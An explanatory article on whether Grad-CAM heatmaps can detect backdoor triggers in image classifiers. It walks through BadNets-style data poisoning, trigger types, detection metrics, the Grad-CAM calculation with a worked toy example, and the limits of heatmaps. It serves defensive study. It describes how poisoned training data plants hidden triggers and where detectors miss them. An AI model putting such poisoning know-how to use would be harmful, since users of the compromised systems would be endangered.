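# Grad-CAM heatmaps as a detector of backdoor triggers in image classifiers

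## Backdoors, heatmaps and the three detection tasks

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour that makes the classifier give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. The classifier behaves normally on other pictures. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, draws a heatmap over a picture to show which regions supported the classifier's answer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) as a general tool for explaining image models, a year before the first papers on backdoors in neural networks. Security researchers later adopted it in the hope that if a trigger such as a sticker decides the answer, the heatmap will highlight the sticker.

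### From pixels to class scores

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image, represented as a grid of pixel values, through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, small grids of learned numbers that slide across the layer's input and respond wherever a certain pattern occurs. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs and how strongly. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. The feature maps keep the rough layout of the image, so a high number in the top left of a map corresponds to something in the top left of the image.

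The last layers reduce the feature maps to one number per class, called the class score or logit. A final step converts these scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

The network learns its filters from labelled images. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, to shrink the gap between its predictions and the labels. Any pattern that predicts the label helps, whether or not a person would think it relevant. An attacker who can tamper with the training images can therefore add a pattern of their own.

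### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a network that classified road signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They used a US dataset of 8,612 images and made copies of some of them with a trigger pasted onto the sign. They tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each roughly the size of a Post-it note relative to the sign. They labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained the network on clean and altered images together. The network learned to recognise ordinary stop signs but to classify stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs.

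The attack worked on 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this kind of attack backdoor poisoning. In a variant called a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct, which makes the tampering harder to spot by eye.

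An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger, and adding more clean images would not help. A customer who receives a trained network will normally run it on a held-out set of labelled pictures and accept it if the accuracy is high enough. An honestly trained road-sign network averaged 90.0% on clean images, and the network with the flower backdoor averaged 90.2%, so a customer choosing on accuracy would have picked the compromised one. The network with the bomb backdoor averaged only 87.1%, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A careful customer with an honest network for comparison might have noticed the drop, but accuracy can fall for many reasons, so the customer could not have traced it to a bomb sticker from the test results alone.

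A customer can receive a backdoored model even from an honest trainer. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) also describes an attacker who leaves poisoned images on the internet for such a trainer to collect. Very few may be enough. In one face-recognition attack reviewed there, which used black-framed glasses as the trigger, about one poisoned image in ten thousand gave a success rate above 90%.

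Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored US network to Swedish road signs, using only clean Swedish images, its average accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network with no backdoor, adapted the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. They also examined a US network trained to misread triggered signs at random, and found three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. This is encouraging for detecting backdoors by looking inside the model, and Grad-CAM normally uses that same layer.

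### Kinds of trigger

A *localised* trigger occupies a small connected part of the image, like the sticker on the stop sign. A *spread-out* trigger changes the whole image slightly, so no single region contains it. A *universal* trigger works on any image, whatever its true class.

Whether a trigger is universal depends on which images it works on, not on where it sits in them, so a faint pattern over the whole picture can be universal and a sticker may not be. For example, the success rates that Gu and colleagues gave for their three stickers cover only stop signs, so they don't show whether the same yellow square would make a classifier label a warning sign as a speed limit. The distinction matters because some detectors depend on a trigger being both localised and universal. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) designed *SentiNet* for such triggers, on the grounds that physical attacks with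 stickers or objects tend to have both properties.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several types of trigger, including patches, blended patterns, natural attributes such as a pair of glasses, and transformations such as a slight warping of the picture. A blended trigger is a second image mixed into the first, for example at one part in five for every pixel. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) points out that methods that look for a suspicious region struggle with blended triggers because the whole picture carries them.

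Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most evaluations used simple, visible patches. Such patches are about the easiest triggers to detect with a heatmap.

### Measuring an attack and a detector

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, which is the class the attacker wants. Researchers normally leave out images that already belong to that class, because the model would probably assign them to it without a trigger. The rate measures how well the backdoor works, not how well a detector does.

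The detector's true positive rate is the share of triggered images that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Some papers give the true negative rate instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.

Suppose a test set holds 100 triggered images and 900 clean ones. The model assigns 94 of the triggered images to the target class, so the attack success rate is 94%. A detector flags 90 of the triggered images and 45 of the clean ones, so its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. A third of its 135 alarms are false. If the same detector checked images from a road camera where one image in 10,000 carried a trigger, it would raise about 500 false alarms for every triggered image. When attacks are this rare, even a 5% false positive rate can make a detector useless in practice.

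The same two rates apply when a detector judges whole models, except that each model counts as one case. Training models takes a lot of compute, so these tests often use few models, which makes the percentages rough.

### Where Grad-CAM fits among saliency methods

A saliency method scores the parts of an input by their importance to the model's output. For images, the result is a heatmap for one image and one class. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) sorts these methods into three families.

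Occlusion methods cover one part of the image at a time, run the model again and record how much the output changes. They are easy to understand but slow, since each covered patch requires another run. Local approximation methods train a second, simpler model to imitate the classifier and derive the explanation from it. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the class score is to small changes in the pixels or in values computed inside the network.

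Grad-CAM is a gradient method, but it measures sensitivity at the feature maps of a late layer, which makes its heatmap coarse but specific to a class. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat and a dog. A pixel-level gradient method produces nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog", while Grad-CAM highlights the matching animal. Class specificity matters for backdoors because the defender wants to know what supported the attacker's class in particular. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it works on existing convolutional networks without retraining, but it requires access to the network's internals.

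Selvaraju and colleagues gave an early example of heatmaps exposing a shortcut that a classifier had learned. They trained it to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they rebalanced the training pictures, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. A backdoor is a similar shortcut, but someone plants it deliberately and it does not show up on the test pictures.

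A heatmap highlights the regions that matter to a classifier's prediction, and every image has some. Even a classifier without a backdoor will produce a hot area on a clean image of a stop sign, most likely on the sign. A defender therefore can't tell from the heatmap alone whether the highlighted region is a trigger or the object the classifier should be using.

### Three tasks and what each requires

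"Detecting a backdoor with Grad-CAM" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always keep them apart.

| Task | Result | Model internals | Clean images | A triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag one suspicious image | Yes or no for that image | Needed if the method uses Grad-CAM | Usually needed for comparison | Only the image under test, which may be clean |
| Locate the trigger | A region of the image | Needed for Grad-CAM, but not for every method | Not needed to draw the heatmap | Needed |
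| Decide whether a model is backdoored | Yes or no for the model | Needed for heatmap-based methods | Usually needed | Not needed, and usually unavailable |

Flagging happens while the system is in use. The defender has to accept or reject each image as it arrives, and must do so quickly if the classifier is steering a car. Every image has a hot region, so the defender needs a further test of whether that region is malicious. Chou and colleagues, for instance, paste the suspect region onto clean images and count how often the model changes its answer.

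Locating means finding where the trigger is in an image that carries one. This helps investigators and anyone who wants to paint over the trigger to recover the correct class. It does not strictly require access to the classifier's internals. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a system that only sends images to the classifier and reads its predictions. The system cuts the image into segments, repaints them one at a time and marks a segment as suspicious if the prediction changes. It skips large segments, because repainting the main object would change the prediction on a clean image too. Even without gradients, then, it is still hard to distinguish a trigger from a legitimate part of the image that affects the prediction.

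Someone who has just downloaded a model needs to decide whether it is backdoored before using it. Huang and colleagues argue that this user has only clean images, since the attacker keeps the triggered ones, and that it is too late by the time a triggered image turns up. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) makes the same assumption for face recognition. Its method searches for a likely trigger, then uses what it finds to judge the model. A heatmap cannot highlight a trigger that is absent from the image, so anyone using heatmaps for this task has to look for an indirect sign of the backdoor. A defender who has the training data can also check it for poisoned images.

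Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. Even if the heatmap marks the trigger exactly in every triggered image, it doesn't help flag those images when the heatmaps of clean images look just as suspicious. Conversely, a detector can reliably flag triggered images from a region that covers only half the trigger.

The evidence on Grad-CAM also divides by task. Calculations can show why a heatmap should highlight a trigger if the network meets their assumptions. Visual comparisons of heatmaps show that this happens in particular images, and studies with human viewers test whether people can use the highlighting. Tests of full detection systems provide true and false positive rates for flagging, but the heatmap is only one component, so it is hard to attribute a good score to the heatmap alone. Scans of models and training data are for defenders who have no known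 triggered image. The most direct evidence on locating triggers comes from experiments in which researchers place the trigger themselves and can measure how much of it the heatmap covers.

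## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap and why the heat can fall on a trigger

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its effect on one class score and adds the weighted maps together. Whether the resulting heatmap shows the trigger depends on those weights, which depend on what the network learned in training.

### The calculation step by step

The user picks an image, a class $c$ and a convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues preferred the last convolutional layer, because its feature maps respond to meaningful parts of objects and the fully connected layers after it discard the positions of those parts. The network processes the image once, which produces $K$ feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$ at the chosen layer and a score $y^c$ for the class. The value of map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $A^k_{ij}$.

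Grad-CAM uses the raw class score, not the probability. The probability depends on the scores of all the classes, and once it is close to 1, small changes in those scores hardly affect it.

The next step works backwards from the score to the feature maps and computes a gradient for every cell:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A cell's gradient is the rate at which the class score would rise if the cell's value rose slightly. With a gradient of 0.5, raising the value by 0.1 would raise the score by about 0.05.

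Grad-CAM then averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of the map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The result, $\alpha^c_k$, is a single weight for map $k$. A large positive weight means that more of this pattern would raise the score of class $c$, and a negative weight means that more would lower it. Using this weight assumes that the layers after the feature maps compute a weighted sum, which is only approximately true in most networks.

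The heatmap $L^c$ is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative totals set to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

If a cell's total is negative, it counts against the class and often belongs to another object in the picture. The standard formula removes these negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted an error whenever the class or the box was wrong. The error rate was 59.65% with the standard formula and 74.98% when they left the negative values in. Replacing the average gradient with the largest gradient barely changed the error rate (59.96%).

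At this point the heatmap is the same size as a feature map, which is 14×14 cells for VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer network. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image by giving each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. For display, the software usually divides every value by the largest, so that the hottest point is 1, and converts the numbers to colours.

An optional last step turns the heatmap into a mask. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the points above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. They used this threshold to find ordinary objects, so it may not suit a sticker.

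### Networks where Grad-CAM equals CAM

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which works only on networks with a particular ending. These networks average each feature map down to one number and compute each class score as a weighted sum of the averages:

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Here $w^c_k$ is the weight the network learned for map $k$ and class $c$. CAM uses these last-layer weights directly, so its heatmap is $\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$.

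Grad-CAM uses the gradient to produce the same heatmap, except that it sets negative values to zero. Raising one cell of a map by a small amount raises the map's average by $1/Z$ of that amount and changes the score by $w^c_k/Z$ of it. The gradient is therefore $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell, and so is its average, $\alpha^c_k$. The factor $1/Z$ is the same for all maps and cancels when the software divides the heatmap by its maximum.

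In such a network, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the heatmap cells $\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}$ add up to the class score $y^c$, apart from any constant that the network adds for the class. Each cell's value at that stage is its exact contribution to the score.

Many standard networks have this ending, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*). VGG-16 does not, so using CAM on it requires replacing the final layers and retraining. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, that raised the share of wrong top answers from 30.38% to 33.40%.

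### A worked example with a trigger in one corner

Take a very small network with two feature maps on a 4×4 grid and two classes, "dog" and the attacker's target class. One map responds to parts of a dog and the other to a sticker. For a picture of a dog with the sticker in the top left corner, the maps are:

```
Object map        Trigger map
0  0  0  0        3  0  0  0
0  2  2  0        0  0  0  0
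0  2  2  0        0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0        0  0  0  0
```

The object map's 16 cells sum to 8, so their average is 0.5. The trigger map's average is 3/16, or 0.1875. Without the sticker, the trigger map is zero everywhere and the object map stays the same.

The network ends in average pooling. The weights for "dog" are 2 for the object map and −1 for the trigger map. The weights for the target class are 0.5 for the object map and 8 for the trigger map.

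| Picture | Dog score | Target score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog without the sticker | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | Dog |
| Dog with the sticker | 1.0 − 0.1875 ≈ 0.81 | 0.25 + 8 × 0.1875 = 1.75 | Target |

This is a working backdoor.

To draw the target's heatmap for the picture with the sticker, Grad-CAM needs the weights $\alpha$. The gradient is 0.5/16 in every cell of the object map and 8/16 in every cell of the trigger map, and these are also the averages. The corner gets 8/16 × 3 = 24/16, and each of the four central cells gets 0.5/16 × 2 = 1/16. For the dog's heatmap, the central cells get 2/16 × 2 = 4/16 and the corner gets −1/16 × 3 = −3/16, which the formula replaces with zero. Leaving out the common factor of 1/16, the two heatmaps are:

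```
Target class      Dog
24 0  0  0        0  0  0  0
0  1  1  0        0  4  4  0
0  1  1  0        0  4  4  0
0  0  0  0        0  0  0  0
```

In the target's heatmap, the corner is 24 times as hot as the dog. After scaling, the corner is 1 and the dog is about 0.04, so a 15% threshold leaves only the corner. The heatmap for the dog class stays on the dog, as it would without the sticker. The cells of the target's heatmap add up to the target's score, (24 + 4)/16 = 1.75.

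The trigger contributes 1.5 to that score, six times the dog's 0.25. The ratio per cell is 24 because the trigger's share comes from one cell and the dog's is divided among four. A small trigger's whole effect has to come from a small area, which makes the trigger easier to spot on a heatmap. A trigger spread over the whole picture would not stand out in this way.

If everything else stays the same, the target wins whenever its weight for the trigger map is above 3, so the result doesn't require a weight of 8. At exactly 3 the two classes tie, and the corner is still nine times as hot as the dog. So in this network, any sticker strong enough to change the answer by raising the target's score also dominates the target's heatmap.

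### Why training gives the trigger a large weight

The weights in the example are invented, but training is likely to produce similar ones. When an attacker poisons pictures of various objects, the objects are evidence for other labels. The trigger is the one feature the pictures share, and it predicts the label the attacker chose almost perfectly.

The trigger looks much the same in every poisoned picture, and natural classes rarely have a feature that is so easy for the network to use. *MM-BD* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoored models from their class scores, gives the example of birds, which come in many species and appear from different angles and in different light.

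The paper also gives a short calculation of how strong the trigger has to be. Suppose that every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and that after training the correct class leads every other class by at least some margin $\tau$ on every training image. Let $x$ be a picture of a dog with its correct label, and let $x+v$ be the same picture with the trigger $v$ added and the label changed to the target class $t$. Then both of these hold:

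$$y^{\text{dog}}(x) - y^{t}(x) \geq \tau$$

$$y^{t}(x+v) - y^{\text{dog}}(x+v) \geq \tau$$

Because the scores are weighted sums, the score of $x+v$ is the score of $x$ plus the score of $v$. Adding the two lines makes $x$ drop out:

$$y^{t}(v) - y^{\text{dog}}(v) \geq 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the dog class's lead and then put the target class ahead. In the 4×4 example, the dog score is 0.75 higher than the target score without the sticker and about 0.94 lower with it, so the sticker shifts the difference by about 1.69.

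The calculation applies to the last step of a real network that ends in average pooling, where the scores are weighted sums of the maps' averages, but not to the whole network, which is not a weighted sum of pixels. This holds only if the trigger adds its own activity and leaves the object's maps unchanged. Gu and colleagues saw roughly this in their road-sign network, where the neurons outside the three groups that detected the trigger behaved the same whether or not the trigger was present.

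The argument has a gap, however, because it concerns the difference between two scores, while a heatmap shows what raises one of them. Suppose the trigger map's weights were −9 for "dog" and 0 for the target class. The sticker would push the dog's score down to about −0.69, so the target would still win by about 0.94. But the target's heatmap would lie entirely on the dog, even though the sticker determined the answer.

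Ordinary training does not usually reach this extreme. Cross-entropy, the standard training objective, raises the labelled class's weight for a feature by as much as it lowers the other classes' weights combined. A trigger that keeps appearing with the target label should therefore gain a positive weight for that class. According to *MM-BD*, the repeated trigger causes abnormally large activations that boost the target class's score, and it also suppresses the other classes' scores.

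A small experiment in the same paper illustrates this with points on a plane, in three classes of 500 training points each. A backdoor planted with 10 poisoned points succeeded on 92% of triggered test points, and one planted with 100 succeeded on 99%. In both cases, the largest lead the target class could reach anywhere on the plane was abnormally large compared with the other classes' largest leads, and the contrast was clearer with 100 poisoned points.

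### Evidence that triggers become strong features

Several experiments fit this account. When Gu and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a trigger of one or a few bright pixels, some filters in the first layer specialised in the trigger. They found no such filters in the first layer of their road-sign network, perhaps because its triggers appeared at many sizes and angles and the network needed several layers to detect them. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adding the trigger to a clean image raised the highest activation in the final convolutional layer.

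*UNICORN* (2023) tested whether the trigger's activity alone was enough to produce the target class. It used a ResNet-18 with a patch trigger, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. It separated the activations that carry the backdoor from the others, then disturbed the others using 100 randomly chosen clean images. The network still gave the target class 95.32% of the time, so a separate "trigger map" is a fair simplification, at least for this network.

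Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, put the idea of a strong feature into a formula. They let $g(k)$ stand for a model's expected performance on images with some feature when the training set contains $k$ other images with it. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

They assume, without proving it, that a trigger is the strongest feature in the training data among features that occur in the same number of images. They argue that a model trained without poisoned images fails to give the attacker's answer and a model trained with all of them succeeds, so the attack's success rate must climb steeply at some number of poisoned images in between. That makes the trigger strong at that point, but natural features might be just as strong.

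They checked the assumption in eight attack settings on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each setting, each on a random half of the training data. They then estimated how much the output on each training image depended on the number of poisoned images. If the assumption is right, this dependence should be far stronger for poisoned images than for clean ones. They measured the difference with the AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, where 50% is guessing. It was between 97.0% and 99.9% in seven settings and only 60.9% in the eighth.

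In the eighth setting, 5% of the images were poisoned, and half of those were already enough that adding one more made no difference. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUROC rose to 99.34%.

This comparison relied on knowing which images were poisoned. Searching for the strongest group of images without that knowledge was a harder test, and the AUROC ranged from 74.4% to 95.5%. The trigger tends to be the strongest feature, but the search did not separate the poisoned images perfectly.

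Strength in this sense describes the effect of training images, not regions of a picture, so it supports the heatmap argument only indirectly. In one clean-label setting, the trigger was easy to identify as a strong feature, with an AUROC of 99.9%, yet the network still classified 75.58% of triggered test images correctly, compared with 86.89% of clean ones. The poisoned images in a clean-label attack belong to the target class, so the trigger need not overrule the object during training. The $2\tau$ calculation does not cover this case, and there is less reason to expect a dominant hot spot.

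In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023), Huang, Ma and colleagues (not the group behind *NeuronInspect*) come closer to asking where in the picture the evidence lies. For each image, their method searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the network's output the same when random noise replaces everything else. It does not use Grad-CAM.

On clean images, the remaining pattern was large and lay on the main object. On images with triggers made of patches or scattered pixels, it was small and lay on the key part of the trigger. Even triggers that covered the whole picture left only small, scattered patterns. Huang, Ma and colleagues conclude that the link between a trigger and its label is much simpler than that between a real object and its label. To check this, they cut the full-size triggers in the poisoned training images down to about 40% of the picture,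 and the attacks still worked about as well. Across twelve attacks, the size of the remaining pattern alone separated triggered test images from clean ones with an average AUROC of 94.90%.

A small decisive region is not proof of an attack, though. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball" even when nobody has tampered with the training data. They also built a backdoor by pasting pictures of hats onto images of cats while keeping the correct label, and argue that such a trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature without further assumptions. Huang and colleagues found natural shortcuts when they applied their own method to a clean set of celebrity photographs. For the gender classifier, the images with the smallest patterns pointed to blond hair and heavy makeup.

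Grad-CAM tends to concentrate heat on a trigger, but no theorem guarantees this for real networks. The heat is most likely to concentrate there when the attack succeeds reliably and the trigger covers few cells of the feature maps, activates maps that ordinary objects barely activate, and works mainly by raising the target class's score. The user must also compute the heatmap for the target class.

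### Coarse cells

Even when the heat comes from the trigger, its position on the image is approximate. If the input is 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14×14 grid stands for a square 16 pixels wide, and a small sticker may fill only part of one. Interpolation then spreads the heat into the neighbouring cells, and the smooth edges it produces add no information about where the sticker ends. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this problem when their heatmaps failed to capture the thin frames of bicycles.

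A heatmap cell also depends on pixels outside the area it covers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "a huge leap of trust" to read a map of late features as a map of the original pixels, though it adds that convolutional networks preserve rough positions.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) changed a VGG-16 so that the layers after the last feature maps could not use the bottom 9 of the maps' 14 rows. Those rows make up almost two thirds of the grid, but only the bottom 24% of the image had no influence on the output, because the upper cells depended on pixels well below their own position. A hot cell may therefore get its value from a trigger some distance away.

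### What averaging the gradients loses

Averaging the gradients over a whole map discards information about where the map matters. This does no harm in a network that ends in average pooling, because the gradient is the same in every cell, but other networks can give each cell a different weight.

Suppose the small network from the example ended in a layer of that kind, and the attacker always put the sticker in the top left corner during training. The network might learn a weight of 0.5 for that corner of the trigger map and zero for the other 15 cells. If a picture has the sticker in the top left and a harmless yellow flower in the bottom right, and the trigger map reaches 3 at both, only the sticker affects the target's score, adding 1.5. But Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by the average of the 16 weights, 1/32, so the flower and the sticker are equally hot in the heatmap.

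Grad-CAM can also understate a trigger's effect. If the weights were 0.5 in the top left and −0.5 in the bottom right, their average would be zero. The trigger map would then contribute nothing to the heatmap, even though the sticker still added 1.5 to the score.

Draelos and Carin proposed a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

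In the flower example, this gives 1.5 in the top left corner and zero in the bottom right. Draelos and Carin prove that for any network with a single fully connected layer after the last feature maps, HiResCAM shows exactly what each cell contributes to the class score. Neither method has such a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as the standard VGG-16.

They measured the difference on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 altered to avoid average pooling. Grad-CAM's heatmaps differed from the actual contributions for every class in both networks. The average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, where zero is a perfect match. Online workers who compared 250 pairs of heatmaps mostly judged the Grad-CAM version bigger and smoother. For dogs, 71% of the answers called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and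 14% called HiResCAM's bigger, though the result was reversed for potted plants.

On the altered ResNet-34, Grad-CAM's bigger highlights matched the network's calculation less well but overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects, at 31.8% against 29.1%. Draelos and Carin object to judging an explanation by its overlap with the object, because the network may have used something else in the picture, as one would expect of a backdoored network.

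This criticism matters for backdoor detection in VGG networks but not at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet, where Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and CAM all give the same heatmap. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained their altered VGG-16 to 87.0% top-five accuracy on ImageNet. They then showed it images with one object in the usable part and another in the bottom strip, which could not affect the output. Grad-CAM still highlighted areas inside the strip.

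They also proved a related result for a simpler network with random starting weights and one layer after the feature maps. If this network has more than 20 filters, the expected heat is positive wherever the image has bright pixels, including in the half of the image that the network cannot use. The theorem does not cover trained networks, but the VGG experiment shows the same fault after training. So a hot region on such a network is weak evidence that the region affected the answer. A sensible check would be to cover the region and run the network again.

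### The choice of class and layer

In the 4×4 example, the heatmap for "dog" would highlight the dog and show no sign of the sticker. Selvaraju and colleagues found something similar with images altered by faint noise to fool a network. The network assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner" for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but the heatmaps for the cat and dog classes still highlighted the correct animals. The researchers present this as a strength of the method, but it also gives someone looking for a trigger a reason to start with the class the network predicted.

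The heatmap also depends on the layer used to compute it. Selvaraju and colleagues found that heatmaps located objects progressively less well as they moved to earlier layers, although those layers have finer grids that might suit small stickers. A trigger as simple as one bright pixel may already have its own filter in an early layer, as in the digit network, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell in advance which layer would show it best.

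### Scaling every heatmap to the same maximum

Dividing a heatmap by its largest value makes its hottest point 1, unless all its cells are zero. The scaled heatmap shows how the heat is distributed but not how much there was before scaling.

In the clean picture of the dog, the target class scores only 0.25, and its heatmap has a value of 1/16 in each of the four central cells. Scaling raises these values to 1. In the picture with the sticker, scaling lowers the corner value from 1.5 to 1. The two scaled heatmaps therefore have equally bright hot spots, which hides the 24-fold difference between the original values.

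The maximum that scaling removes can be useful. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues drew heatmaps for a network's five most likely classes and used a threshold on the maximum to reject classes that were not in the picture. Each class counted as a success if the method rejected it correctly or if the hottest point fell on the right object. Grad-CAM succeeded 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for a rival method. To use the maximum, a defender has to save it before scaling and compare it with the same network's maximums on clean images.

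## What people see when they compare heatmaps

The simplest way to check whether a real network's heatmaps highlight a trigger is to compare them by eye for images with and without the trigger. Researchers have also tested what people conclude from heatmaps, though mostly with accidental shortcuts rather than planted triggers.

### One traffic sign, two networks

*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* compares two versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on 43 classes of German traffic signs. One was clean, and the other had a backdoor triggered by a small square. The researchers gave both networks four images of a sign: one with no trigger, one with the original trigger, one with a reconstructed trigger and one with both triggers. For each network and image, they drew one Grad-CAM heatmap for the true label and one for the target label, 16 in all.

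The researchers included the reconstructed trigger because a real defender would not have the original. They searched for a pattern that would push images towards the target label and found one that looked much like the attacker's square. The version with both triggers covers the case where a defender unknowingly adds the reconstruction to an image that the attacker has already altered.

In the clean network, the heatmaps for the two labels differed, but adding a trigger hardly changed either. In the backdoored network, the target label's heat lay on the trigger in all three triggered versions, and the true label's heatmap looked different. The clean network is a valuable control because it shows that a network does not necessarily react to a square on a traffic sign, even though the square is conspicuous.

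It is puzzling that the backdoored network produced little heat for either label on the sign without a trigger, since it classified 96.9% of clean images correctly.

The researchers then measured the activations in the last convolutional layer, which has 128 feature maps. They calculated the sum of the activations' sizes, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest single value. Adding a trigger raised all three, and the largest value rose most, as one would expect if the trigger activates a few cells strongly. In the 4×4 example of the dog with a sticker, the sticker raises the sum from 8 to 11, the root of the squares from 4 to 5, and the largest value from 2 to 3. The largest value has the biggest proportional rise.

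They also tested whether these strong activations mattered by removing the neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 7, the attack success rate fell from 81.6% to 48.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.9% to 95.2%. Lowering the threshold to 6 reduced the success rate to 43.0%, but accuracy dropped by another four points. So a good part of the backdoor's effect depended on the strong activations, but almost half of the triggered images still fooled the network without them. This is better evidence than the heatmaps alone because the test changed the network and measured the results over a test set.

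### A chest scan at three stages of training

In *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues planted backdoors in a DenseNet-121 trained to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays. They added triggers, ranging from a single black pixel to a 4×4 square, to 40% of the training images. With a 3×3 trigger in the centre of the image, the attack success rate reached 99.9%.

Researchers drew heatmaps for one example scan, with and without the trigger, after 1, 4 and 12 epochs (passes through the training data). In the final convolutional layer, the heat on the clean scan lay over the middle of the lungs. On the triggered scan, at all three epochs, it moved towards the breastbone, where the trigger was.

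Nwadike and colleagues repeated this with a middle layer, the 207th of 287. The heat there also moved to the trigger and marked it more precisely, most noticeably at epochs 1 and 4. They suggest that the effect was weaker at epoch 12 because the network had begun to overfit, or fit its training images too closely.

Earlier layers locate ordinary objects less well than later ones, but they may already detect a trigger as simple as a few pixels. The researchers chose a middle layer whose feature maps were the same size as the final layer's, so the finer result did not come from a finer grid. A defender who suspects a very small trigger would therefore do well to draw heatmaps from more than one layer.

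This comparison includes no heatmaps from a clean network. Its conditions also favoured detection, since heat on the breastbone looks wrong to anyone who expects a diagnosis to depend on the lungs. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test triggers in places where a radiologist might expect signs of disease. A radiologist would have no reason to question heat there.

### From a few pictures to a rate

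These pictures show that heat can move to a trigger in a trained network, but not how often it does. If Grad-CAM marked the trigger in only one image in five, researchers who looked at 20 images would still have a 99% chance of finding at least one to print. Nothing suggests that either group chose its example this way, but a reader cannot tell from the picture whether it did.

Nwadike and colleagues also help the reader by circling the trigger in red and putting the clean scan beside the triggered one. A reader who knows where the trigger is will count a vague warm patch nearby as a hit. A defender checking incoming images has no circle or clean copy, and may not know that there is a trigger.

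The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows how much counting can add to looking at heatmaps. Its example is a classifier that has learned to answer "automobile" whenever a white square appears in the corner of the image. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on that corner in 100% of images with the square, but also in 92% of images without it. For a plain gradient method, the figures were 96% and 56%.

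The textbook treats the 92% as a point in Grad-CAM's favour, because the heatmap exposes the shortcut even when the square is missing. That is fair if the task is to judge the model. But a defender who flagged every image with a hot corner as altered would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 92%, which is useless for finding altered images. A figure with only a few marked images would not have shown the false positives.

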